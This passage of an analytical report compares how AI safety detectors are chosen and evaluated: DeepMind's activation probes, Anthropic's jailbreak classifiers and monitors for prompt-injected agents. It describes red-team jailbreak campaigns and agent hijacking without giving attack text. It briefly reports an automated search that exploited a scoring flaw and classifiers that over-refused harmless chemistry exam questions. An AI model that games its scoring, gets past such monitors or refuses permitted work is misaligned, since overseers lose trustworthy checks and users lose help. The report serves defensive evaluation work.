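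The team chose an architecture by its error on the test sets, applying the same weights to all nine. The selected design beat the older ones by a statistically clear margin. Because the test error was also used for selection, the winner's published score is probably slightly too favourable.

Counting each of the nine error rates once would give one of the probes, the attention probe, a test error of 7.3%, but the paper reports 3.53%. The published scores match, to rounding, a formula that first averages the sets of each kind:

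test error = (50 × A + 2 × H + 5 × M) / 57,

where A is the mean false-positive rate on the two ordinary sets, H the mean on the two sets of hard negatives, and M the mean miss rate on the five attack sets. Each attack set then has a weight of only 1/57. A detector that missed every long attack and made no other mistake would have a test error of 1.75%, lower than any detector in the comparison. One that flagged nothing at all would score 8.8%, which is better than two of the 16 detectors.

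### Long attacks

The next table shows six of the 16. Its third column applies the weights to only the two short sets, which contain the kinds of prompt found in the validation data.

| Detector | Test error | Weighted error on the two short sets | False alarms, long ordinary traffic | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 6.06% |
| Rolling-attention probe (the team's choice) | 2.64% | 1.4% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
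| Attention probe | 3.53% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Rolling-attention probe, 20 heads, MultiMax | 4.50% | 1.1% | 6.53% | 0.0% |
| Mean linear probe | 6.18% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 38.14% | 1.9% | 82.14% | 0.0% |

The attention probe misses seven in eight long attacks but still ranks above a 20-head rolling-attention probe that misses none. Catching all the long attacks lowers the 20-head probe's test error by about 1.5 points relative to the attention probe's, but its false alarms on long ordinary prompts add about 2.9 points. The 20-head probe also misses about half as many multi-turn and rewritten attacks as the attention probe, but it wrongly flags 24.59% of the multi-turn hard negatives, compared with the attention probe's 3.28%.

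The mean linear probe misses nearly every long attack, as well as 70% of the known jailbreaks and 63% of the multi-turn attacks. These failures would be hard to infer from its test error of 6.18% alone.

The probes differ in how they combine their scores for individual tokens. The mean linear probe averages them, so a harmful request of 90 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 gets one ten-thousandth of the weight. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can still dilute the request. MultiMax, which the team introduced, has several "heads" that score tokens in different ways. It adds up each head's highest score, so harmless text cannot dilute the request.

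But with MultiMax, every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of setting off the probe, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would set it off 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens would do so 59% of the time. As a compromise, the team chose a design that averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

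Attention probes can learn to handle long prompts. When the team trained on some, the attention probe missed only 1.34% of long attacks, and its test error of 2.38% was the lowest of any probe. Including long prompts made training cost 22 times as much, because their activations do not fit in the accelerators' memory.

Detectors that read text have the same weakness at much shorter lengths. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short labelled texts inside harmless Wikipedia passages and tested 15 configurations of ready-made safety classifiers on the combined texts. As the total length rose from about 250 words to about 32,000, average recall fell by 50 points on unsafe texts and by about one point on safe ones. When they filled the space with copies of the unsafe text instead, recall fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss comes from diluting the unsafe text with harmless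 text.

The classifiers' ranking also changed with text length. WildGuard had the fourth-highest recall on the shortest texts, at 86%, and the second-lowest on the longest, at 0.09%. Part of that drop occurred because about 40% of its outputs on the longest texts were unreadable and counted as errors. A developer with only short validation texts would have had no reason to avoid WildGuard.

### Why the validation data gave no warning

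DeepMind's validation data had the same gap. On the two short test sets, the attention probe has a weighted error of 1.2%, slightly lower than the 1.4% of the probe the team chose. Even the MultiMax probe that flags 82% of long ordinary prompts scores better on these sets than the mean linear probe. No choice of weights would have exposed the failure on long attacks, because weights only scale measured error rates, and the validation data provided none for long attacks.

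The paper's overview of the data marks only the two short sets as used for validation, but an appendix lists validation counts for other sets, including 429 long attacks. The results fit the overview better. A developer can always get an error of about 9% by setting the threshold so high that the probe flags nothing, so a test error of 38% would be hard to explain if the team had tuned the thresholds on long ordinary prompts with a weight of 50.

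This problem is well known in domain generalisation, the study of how models cope with data from new sources. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) compares two ways to select a model for an unfamiliar source. One uses pooled validation data from the training sources, which, according to the paper, may not be a good guide to performance elsewhere. The other reserves a separate source for selection. The paper also cites *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which found that specialised methods lost most of their advantage on one popular benchmark when researchers could no longer use the test source to select models.

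For DeepMind, the second approach would have meant a validation set of long prompts. A modest set would probably have been feasible, since long prompts were demanding mainly in training and the team already ran every probe on long test prompts. But it would have needed separate attacks. The team had to remove 1,711 of its 2,147 long attack prompts from the evaluation because they came from requests that also appeared in the training data.

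Hard negatives were missing from the validation data too. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that probes that rely on a few high-scoring tokens wrongly flag experts who use sensitive terms for harmless purposes. Their probe averages its eight highest-scoring windows, so one alarming word is not enough to flag a conversation, and training also penalises isolated spikes in harmless conversations. In tests on biological and chemical weapons, this raised recall by about 36% over strong earlier probes at a false-positive rate of 1%. Fewer false alarms on hard negatives would barely improve a probe's result under DeepMind's metric, because hard negatives have a weight of 2 in 57 in the test error and none in the validation loss.

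*Speculative Probing* (2026), a paper from another team, uses the MultiMax design as a baseline in four classification tasks and keeps the training epoch with the highest validation accuracy. The data are balanced, so accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, whereas DeepMind's metric gives false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of misses. The validation and test examples are two halves of one pool, so neither half could reveal a failure on a new kind of input.

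### Seeds and architectures

Choosing the seed with the lowest validation loss, instead of the median seed, lowered the test error by 0.8 points on average across the architectures, and by 0.3 in the median case. Architecture mattered more, as the best design had a test error nearly four points below that of the mean linear probe, more than ten times the median gain from choosing a seed. The DeepMind team therefore advises developers to work on architecture before they put much effort into extra seeds.

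That comparison may overstate the case, because the mean linear probe is a weak baseline. On a group of public datasets, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while a logistic regression from earlier work, also linear, reached 0.94. The team attributes the gap to training settings it had tuned for much larger probes. The best architecture beats the attention probe by only about 1.1 points, not far above the average gain from choosing a seed.

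Probe performance also depends on the test data. On the public datasets, where training and test examples come from the same distribution, the attention probe was among the best designs.

Choosing seeds by validation loss achieved only about a third of the possible improvement. An oracle that chose each seed by its test error would have reduced the error by 2.1 points on average. The best of the 100 attention probes had a test error of 1.8%, half that of the probe the team's procedure selected. It almost certainly caught most of the long attacks, since missing 88% of them alone adds 1.5 points to the error. For one type of linear probe, the selected seed was slightly worse than the median.

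Part of an oracle's advantage is luck with a particular test set, but the team suspects that a better mix of validation data would bring its choices closer to the best seeds. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed in several case studies that models which do equally well on ordinary held-out data can behave very differently on harder tests, even when they differ only in their seed. This situation is usually called *underspecification*, after that paper. If the validation data contain no hard cases, choosing among such models is partly a matter of chance.

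### A weight of 1 instead of 5

The team first gave misses a weight of 1. It found that this led to fewer false alarms but extremely high miss rates, so it raised the weight to 5. An appendix reports the earlier results. The ranks in the next table cover the 15 detectors that appear in both comparisons.

| Detector | Long attacks missed, weight 5 | Long attacks missed, weight 1 | Rank, weight 5 | Rank, weight 1 |
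|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 6.06% | 1 | 8 |
| Rolling-attention probe (the team's choice) | 3.03% | 9.96% | 5 | 2 |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 92.21% | 8 | 3 |
| Rolling-attention probe, 20 heads, MultiMax | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10 | 14 |
| Mean linear probe | 99.13% | 100% | 12 | 9 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has no threshold to adjust and made the same errors both times, yet it fell from first place to eighth. The attention probe rose to third even though it missed 92% of long attacks. The mean linear probe missed all the long attacks and 83% to 93% of the multi-turn, jailbreak and rewritten ones. It still outranked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which missed at most 55% on any set.

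At a weight of 1, a detector that flags nothing has a test error of 1.9%, lower than that of five of the 15 detectors. At this weight, the weighted error comes close to favouring a detector that flags nothing, much as accuracy does.

The higher weight also reduced the miss rate of the probe the team chose from 70% to 42% on the rewritten attacks, but raised its false-positive rate on short ordinary prompts from 0.21% to 0.7%.

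The team thus chose a weight by looking at the results rather than by working out how bad a miss and a false alarm would each be. Flores and colleagues want evaluators to derive the metric from the decision that a detector informs. DeepMind's approach is easier, and perhaps no one could have quantified the harm of a missed cyber-attack in advance. But a weight chosen this way partly reflects which detectors happened to be in the comparison.

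### An average or a maximum

Even so, explicit weights have an advantage over accuracy or F1, because someone who disagrees with them can calculate what would change, which a single accuracy figure does not allow. At the published thresholds, the 20-head probe overtakes the attention probe once the weight on misses exceeds about 7.2, so a developer who thinks misses deserve a weight of 10 would reverse their order. This calculation is approximate because a new weight would also move the thresholds.

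The drawback of averaging is that strong results on some sets can offset a collapse on another. Missing every long attack raises a detector's weighted error by as much as wrongly flagging an extra 4% of long ordinary prompts. The team may consider that a fair trade-off, but nothing in the paper suggests that it chose it deliberately. The trade-off depends partly on how many attack sets the team built. If it had split the known jailbreaks into five sets, each attack set would have counted for less, and missing every long attack would have raised the error by about half as much.

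The team had used a metric without this weakness earlier in the project, when it searched for new architectures with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps those that score well. The search started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. It minimised the largest of several weighted error rates, so a good result on one could not offset a bad result on another. The weights were 200 for false alarms on short ordinary traffic, 40 for false alarms on long traffic, 6.7 for false alarms on harmless security prompts, and 4 for misses on both short and long attacks. To score 0.4 or lower, a probe had to miss no more than 10% of either kind of attack and flag no more than 0.2% of short ordinary prompts and 1% of long ones.

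This target reverses the order of the two probes when applied to the published test results. The attention probe scores 3.5, because of the long attacks it misses, and the 20-head probe scores 2.6, because of its false alarms on long traffic. The search also used some long prompts for validation. Its final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and had a test error of 2.53%, about the same as the team's chosen probe. The team did not vary the maximum and the long prompts separately, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from each.

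A maximum doesn't reflect improvements in any error but the worst, and, like worst-group accuracy, it is sensitive to noise. The team believes a large early gain in the search came from lucky seeds, and it trained each design from several seeds to reduce this effect.

An automated search can also exploit flaws in how a metric counts cases. In a separate search for prompts that get past the safeguards, AlphaEvolve began producing prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring treated a missing response as a success. The team fixed this by counting a missing response as a failure.

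A developer who prefers to select by an average can reduce the risk by also setting a limit on the miss rate for each kind of attack. The team had tried fixed cut-offs on false-positive rates, but dropped them because small changes in a detector could make its score jump. A limit on misses would have the same problem near the cut-off, but the attention probe would have exceeded it by a wide margin. Both this limit and selecting by the maximum instead of the average require validation examples of every kind of attack they cover. With only DeepMind's two short validation sets, the attention probe would have passed under either method.

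## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers: comparing models at a fixed refusal rate

Google DeepMind had to decide how heavily to weight a missed attack against a false alarm. A developer who cannot choose that weight may still know how many harmless requests a product can refuse before users give up on it. Anthropic starts from such a limit, setting competing classifiers to refuse the same small share of ordinary conversations and then comparing how many attacks each one misses.

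The classifiers protect Anthropic's Claude models against jailbreaks, mainly attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) introduced the method of training classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) introduced versions that need less compute, including probes.

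### A limit instead of a price

The developer chooses a model m and a threshold t to

maximise recall(m, t) subject to false-positive rate(m, t) ≤ α,

where α is the limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. In 1933 they proved that, for a given false-positive rate, the detector with the highest recall is one that flags an example when its likelihood ratio exceeds a cut-off. The limit determines the cut-off.

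Minimising the expected loss from errors leads to the same kind of rule, so at a given prevalence each limit implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. For the earlier detector with two normal distributions, a limit of 0.1% gives a threshold of 3.09, a recall of 14% and a likelihood ratio of about 65 at the threshold. This threshold minimises expected loss if a miss is as bad as 1.5 false alarms at a prevalence of 1%, or 153 false alarms at a prevalence of 0.01%.

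A threshold set by a limit on the false-positive rate stays the same when prevalence changes. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example whose numbers fit the same two distributions. With a 5% limit, the threshold is 1.65 whatever the mix of classes. The most accurate threshold falls from 1.00 when the classes are equally common to 0.65 when positives are twice as common as negatives, and the false-positive rate rises from 16% to 25.7%.

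The review *Imbalanced classification* (2020) points out that minimising cost requires knowing the costs and gives no explicit control over the false-positive rate. A limit on the false-positive rate is also easy to apply to real traffic without labels, because nearly all ordinary conversations are harmless and the share that a classifier refuses is therefore close to its false-positive rate. That share is a poor guide to how many refusals are correct, which also depends on how common harmful conversations are.

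A threshold that keeps the refusal rate within the limit on a sample may not do so on new conversations. In simulations in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016), the true rate exceeded the limit about half the time when the threshold was set to make the sample rate match the limit. The paper's method sets a stricter threshold, so that the true rate exceeds the limit only with a small probability that the user chooses. For a limit of 0.1% and a probability of 5%, this requires at least 2,995 harmless conversations, since 0.999 to the power of 2,995 is about 0.05.

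### Crossing ROC curves and partial AUROC

A detector's ROC curve plots its recall against its false-positive rate as the threshold moves. If one detector's curve is above another's everywhere, it has higher recall at any limit on the false-positive rate. If the curves cross, the better detector depends on the limit.

Let P be the detector with two normal distributions. Suppose a second detector, Q, gives safe examples the same scores as P, but its scores for unsafe examples have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2. Q therefore separates some unsafe examples clearly from safe ones, but gives others scores typical of safe examples.

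| False-positive rate | Recall of P | Recall of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 38% |
| 1% | 37% | 53% |
| 5% | 64% | 67% |
| 10% | 76% | 73% |
| 20% | 88% | 80% |

The curves cross at a false-positive rate of 6.7%. P has the higher AUROC, 0.92 against 0.87, but at a false-positive limit of 0.1% it catches about a third as many unsafe examples as Q. AUROC averages recall over false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, so rates below 1% make up a hundredth of the range.

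Partial AUROC covers only a chosen range of false-positive rates. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the average recall there. Between 0.1% and 10%, Q's average recall is 0.65 and P's is 0.60. If the range extends to 20%, P's average is slightly higher, so the developer has to choose the range as carefully as a single limit.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared Anthropic's detectors over this range of 0.1% to 10%, but spaced the rates logarithmically, so that 0.1% to 1% counts as much as 1% to 10%. On that scale, Q's lead over P grows, with Q scoring 0.54 and P scoring 0.40. They chose this metric because they considered ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false-positive rates and recall at a single rate too noisy.

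Their results also show that validation loss and partial AUROC can give very different pictures of the same model. One of their detectors for prompts about biological weapons retrained only the last layer of a large language model. By partial AUROC, it did about as well as a separate classifier that takes a quarter as much compute to run as the large model. But its validation loss was as high as that of much smaller models with far worse test results, so a developer selecting by loss would probably have discarded it. The disagreement may come partly from the data, because Cunningham and colleagues calculated the loss on artificial prompts like those used in training, and the partial AUROC on a test set that included unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak.

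### Probes at a refusal rate of 0.1%

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares probes at the same refusal rate. The Anthropic team set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The team then ran the probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers, people who test a system by attacking it, had tried to obtain dangerous information. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the training data. The team scored each probe by its attack success rate, based on harmful answers that the probe did not flag at any point.

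| What the team varied | Lowest attack success rate | Higher attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Layers that the probe reads | all layers, about 1.4% | every second or every fourth layer |
| Training loss | smoothing and softmax weighting together | either one alone; neither (the highest) |
| Length of the smoothing window | about 16 tokens | no smoothing, or a much longer window |
| Type of detector | probe combined with a small language model | either one alone, or two language models combined |

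Smoothing averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, as DeepMind's chosen probe also does. Softmax weighting concentrates training on the tokens with the highest harm scores. Without it, training would push up the probe's score on a harmless opening because some conversations that start that way later turn harmful. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest, reports that removing either change roughly triples the attack success rate, which would bring it to about 4%.

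Smoothing is meant to prevent false alarms, but at a fixed refusal rate it also reduces the number of missed attacks. When a probe raises fewer false alarms on WildChat, the team can lower its threshold until it again refuses 0.1% of conversations, and the lower threshold catches more attacks. Better training data on harmless topics can help in the same way. When Sharma and colleagues added artificial harmless examples to the training data, robustness to jailbreaks improved by over 40%.

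The best probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller of two language-model classifiers and almost matched the larger one, which is based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked best, probably because they tend to make different mistakes. The team chose the weights for the combination that minimised attack success on the test set, which makes the result look better than it should, but equal weights did nearly as well. A version that ran the language model only when the probe's score was high also beat the language model alone, using about a hundredth of the computation.

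### Finished systems on real traffic

Recorded attacks cannot show how attackers would adapt to a new classifier, so the team also paid red-teamers to attack four complete systems. It counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries |
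|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe first, probe and classifier if needed | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The team set the first two systems to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on real traffic the first refused almost twice as many requests as the second. The case for the second system still holds, because it had both fewer refusals and fewer vulnerabilities per query. The fourth system refused more real requests than the third, so part of its lower vulnerability rate may come from refusing more.

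The counts are also too small for a firm ranking. If the second system were no more robust than the first, red-teamers would still find two or fewer vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries about one time in five. The team changed some of the questions and the payments for the last two systems, which makes those systems harder to compare with the first two.

Results also depend on who is attacking. In the bounty programme, no single jailbreak got detailed answers to all the target questions from the third system. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

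### The harmless questions that an average hides

Anthropic's first prototype shows why a comparison of robustness needs a limit on refusals. Sharma and colleagues estimate that red-teamers spent over 3,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version blocked more of the recorded attacks while refusing about 1.74% of traffic. Because it was better on both measures, ranking the two did not require a fixed refusal rate. However, the red-teamers had never attacked the later version directly.

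For a further pair of classifiers, aimed at chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues used explicit limits. One classifier read prompts and the other read answers, so there were two thresholds to set. They tried combinations of the two and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding any of three limits:

- 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on WildChat conversations with several turns
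- a false-positive rate of 5% on WildChat conversations with a single turn
- 5 percentage points of extra refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful

Anthropic then ran the system on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai's free and paying users and compared its refusals with those of the same model without classifiers. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. According to Anthropic's summary of the 2025 paper, this increase was not statistically significant. The success rate of artificial jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%.

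The small average increase hid much higher refusal rates on some harmless chemistry questions.

| Harmless test set | Refusals due to the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science | 26.05% |

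The classifiers blocked 26% of the GPQA questions, 17 times the rate for MMLU. These are exam questions, so that figure does not measure how often the system would refuse a working chemist. Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers lacked the expertise to judge difficult technical content.

In the experiments on worst-group accuracy, good recall on blond people could hide poor recall on blond men. Here, a low overall refusal rate could hide frequent refusals in a small group of safe conversations. If one safe conversation in 1,000 resembled the GPQA questions, blocking 26% of that group would add 0.026 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. A classifier could block all of them and still meet a limit of 0.1%, provided it blocked no other safe conversations.

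Two detectors with the same overall refusal rate can also wrongly flag different people. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did, although all refused 0.1% of WildChat. Attack success rates at that setting do not reflect this difference.

A developer can protect such a group by giving it its own limit, as Sharma and colleagues did for the prompts in OR-Bench. A limit on graduate-level chemistry would probably require a higher threshold and let more jailbreaks through, unless the classifier improved. To test whether larger classifiers would help, Sharma and colleagues held robustness to jailbreaks fixed instead of the refusal rate, and measured false positives on the two chemistry exams. Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of the harmless questions.

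## Detectors of hijacked agents: a good ranking and mostly false alerts

Anthropic counted refusals on ordinary conversations, where attacks are rare, but developers of detectors for hijacked agents have mostly used test sets in which attacks are common. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that had both classes. None of the evaluations varied that share. Only four reported a metric that covers all thresholds, such as AUROC, and six did not test on data from a second benchmark.

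Abbasi and colleagues then ran the missing tests on two benchmarks. The first, AgentDrift, has 12,536 synthetic sessions, written by a Llama language model, that cover e-mail, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. An injected instruction hijacks the agent in 5,536 of them. The rest are 4,000 ordinary sessions, 1,500 hard negatives and 1,500 failed attacks. The standard test set has 831 hijacked sessions and 825 safe ones, of which 225 are hard negatives. The second benchmark, AgentDojo, provides recorded runs of five commercial models. The comparison used 2,294 runs in which the attacker succeeded and 392 without an attack.

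| Detector | What it reads |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | ten features of a session, such as its length, the variety of tools and the length of their outputs |
| Behaviour and tools | the same features, plus how often the agent called each tool |
| Call sequence | the same features, plus the order of the tool calls |
| Step embeddings | a numerical summary of the text of each call and its output |
| Full text | the words in every call and output, including the attacker's |
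| AlignmentCheck | the user's request and the agent's actions, but not the tools' outputs |

The first five are small models that Abbasi and colleagues trained themselves. AlignmentCheck is a prompt released by Meta that instructs a language model to check, after each action, whether the agent is pursuing a goal the user did not set. Abbasi and colleagues ran it with Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and did not train it on either benchmark.

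### Twelve false alerts for each true one

A security team needs to know how many of its alerts will be real. Suppose it audits N sessions and attackers have hijacked a share p of them. The detector then raises p × recall × N true alerts and (1 − p) × false-positive rate × N false ones, so

precision = p × recall / [p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate].

The behaviour-and-tools detector has an AUROC of 0.879. Abbasi and colleagues set its threshold to flag 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data, which gave a recall of 77.1% and a false-positive rate of 19.2% on the test set. At an attack rate of 2%, 1,000 sessions include 20 hijacked ones. The detector catches about 15.4 of these and flags about 188 of the 980 safe sessions. Its precision is 15.4/203.6, or 0.076, which means 12.2 false alerts for each true one.

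On the test set, where half of the sessions are hijacked, the same threshold gives a precision of about 80%. The ratio of true to false alerts shows where the difference comes from:

true alerts / false alerts = [p / (1 − p)] × [recall / false-positive rate].

The first factor, the ratio of attacks to safe sessions, is about 1 on the test set and 1/49 at an attack rate of 2%. At 0.1% it is 1/999, and precision falls to 0.4%. The second factor, recall divided by the false-positive rate, describes the detector at its threshold and is about 4 in both cases. For half of the alerts to be real at a 2% attack rate, recall has to be 49 times the false-positive rate. A detector with this recall could then flag at most 1.6% of safe sessions.

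An AUROC of 0.879 sounds better than this because it compares one hijacked session with one safe session. On average, a hijacked session outscores 87.9% of safe ones, which leaves about 119 out of 980 safe sessions with higher scores.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 294 | 5.4% |
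| AlignmentCheck (Llama 3.3) | 0.856 | 76.9% | 17.3% | 185 | 8.3% |
| Behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 203 | 7.6% |
| Call sequence | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 58 | 23.8% |
| Full text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 15 | 100% |

The full-text detector flagged none of the 825 safe sessions, and the step-embedding detector flagged about one in 1,000. Both results depended on how the benchmark's sessions were written.

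AlignmentCheck also has its own decision rule, which flags a session if the language model flags any action in it. At a 2% attack rate, this rule has a precision of 7.3% with Llama 3.3 and 5.4% with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Precision also depends on the mix of safe sessions. The behaviour-and-tools detector wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if every safe session were ordinary and 0.039 if every one were a hard negative. The 0.076 figure assumes the benchmark's mix, with 27% hard negatives. Replacing that mix with hard negatives alone would lower precision as much as halving the attack rate to 1%. Abbasi and colleagues therefore recommend stating the mix of safe examples with every precision figure and reporting the false-positive rate separately for each kind.

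A stricter threshold does not always remove the false alarms. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from four combinations of dataset and agent monitor. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms came from safe runs. True and false alarms were mixed together when sorted by score, so no threshold separated them. These were benchmark runs, and the share of false alarms would be higher if attacks were rarer. For example, if half of a benchmark's runs were unsafe and half of a detector's alarms were false, the same detector would raise 49 false alarms for each true one at a 2% attack rate.

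### AUROC or AUPRC

AUPRC reflects false alerts more directly because it averages precision over all levels of recall. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) reported both metrics for a simple classifier that uses the words in a model's answers to detect successful jailbreaks. On answers from Gemma, where about 2% of examples were positive, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.670 and an AUPRC of 0.051. On answers from distilgpt2, a weaker model where jailbreaks succeeded more often, the figures were 0.702 and 0.180.

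Much of the fall in AUPRC from 0.180 on distilgpt2 to 0.051 on Gemma probably comes from lower prevalence. A detector that scores at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, while its AUROC is 0.5 at any prevalence. The Gemma result is thus about two and a half times the chance level. Luo and Gowda counted 16 successful jailbreaks on distilgpt2 and only four on Gemma. If the two test sets were the same size, about 8% of the distilgpt2 examples were positive, and 0.180 is also a little over twice the chance level. With only four positives, neither AUPRC nor AUROC is reliable on Gemma.

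Luo and Gowda call AUPRC particularly informative for imbalanced classes and cite two well-known papers in support. The older is *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* by Davis and Goadrich (2006), who argue that ROC curves can look too good when negatives are plentiful, because a large change in the number of false positives barely changes the false-positive rate. They also prove that one detector's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere if and only if its precision-recall curve does. AUROC and AUPRC can therefore rank two detectors differently only if the detectors' curves cross.

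Their example has 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. Detector I has a lower AUROC than detector II (0.813 compared with 0.875) but a much higher AUPRC (0.514 compared with 0.038). Detector I ranks more than half of the positives very high and the others low. With detector II, fewer negatives rank above each positive on average (250, compared with 374), but hardly any positives are near the top. Detector I is clearly the better choice for someone who can check only 20 cases.

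Davis and Goadrich also warn against joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines. In one of their examples, a detector's only known point is a precision of 100% at a recall of 2%. A straight line from there to the end of the curve gives an AUPRC of 0.50, but the correct value is 0.031. A hyperparameter search that used straight lines could overrate a detector because its few most confident alerts were correct.

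The second paper, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015), includes a real case in which the best tool depends on the metric. Five tools searched for microRNA genes in a worm's genome, with 111 positives among 13,555 candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886 against 0.772 for MiRFinder, but MiRFinder had the highest AUPRC, 0.106 against 0.054 for RNAmicro. In the paper's simulations, two classifiers had the same AUROC of 0.8 although one ranked many more positives near the top, much like the tie on the fraud data.

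McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the idea that AUPRC is generally better for rare classes. They rewrite both metrics as averages over the positive examples. For each positive, take its score as the threshold and calculate the false-positive rate and the share of all examples flagged. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of (false-positive rate)

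AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of (false-positive rate / share flagged).

Dividing by the share flagged gives more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking. Suppose a detector ranks ten transcripts, with the two unsafe ones second and sixth. Swapping either unsafe transcript with the safe one just above it corrects one mistake.

| Ranks of the unsafe transcripts | AUROC | AUPRC | Caught if an analyst opens one | Caught if an analyst opens five |
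|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0 | 2 |

AUROC rises equally with either correction, but AUPRC rises much more with the one at the top. McDermott and colleagues prove that this holds in general. An analyst with time to read only one transcript should prefer the correction at the top, but one with time to read five should prefer the other. So the dispute over the two metrics is partly about which thresholds matter, and class imbalance alone does not settle that.

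McDermott and colleagues also prove that AUPRC can favour subgroups in which positives are more common, because those subgroups supply most of the high scores. They simulated model selection with two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking about equally in both groups, whereas selecting by AUPRC mostly improved it in the first group and, in the more realistic of two simulations, worsened it in the second. On four real datasets the effect was mild, and it was mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. If attackers targeted banking agents far more often than coding agents, a developer who selected by AUPRC might get a detector that ranks banking sessions well and coding sessions badly.

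"A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance" recommends AUROC when nobody has specified how bad each kind of error is, when misses are especially harmful, or when several groups need equal treatment. It recommends AUPRC when false positives are the worse error and fairness between groups is not a concern. The paper found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced classes, 167 of them without a citation. Another 144 cited Davis and Goadrich, who recommended looking at the precision-recall curve but never claimed that the area under it was the better metric.

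The advice to use AUROC when misses are serious does not suit rare attacks very well. The reasoning is that a developer who fears misses will set a low threshold, so mistakes near the top of the ranking will not affect which positives get caught. But at the threshold that Abbasi and colleagues chose, the behaviour-and-tools detector already sends a fifth of all sessions to an analyst. Few teams could review many more sessions than that, however much they feared a miss, yet most of the range that AUROC averages over lies below that threshold.

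### Replies since 2024

Later papers have not settled the dispute. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) say there are no grounds for calling AUROC misleading when positives are rare. They argue that it measures only how well a model separates the classes, and that no value of it, however high, shows that a model is useful. They object to AUPRC because it mixes this separation with prevalence and ignores true negatives. They also reject partial AUROC, which Cunningham and colleagues chose for Anthropic's detectors, because it relies on a minimum recall or a maximum false-positive rate that is not based on how harmful each kind of error is.

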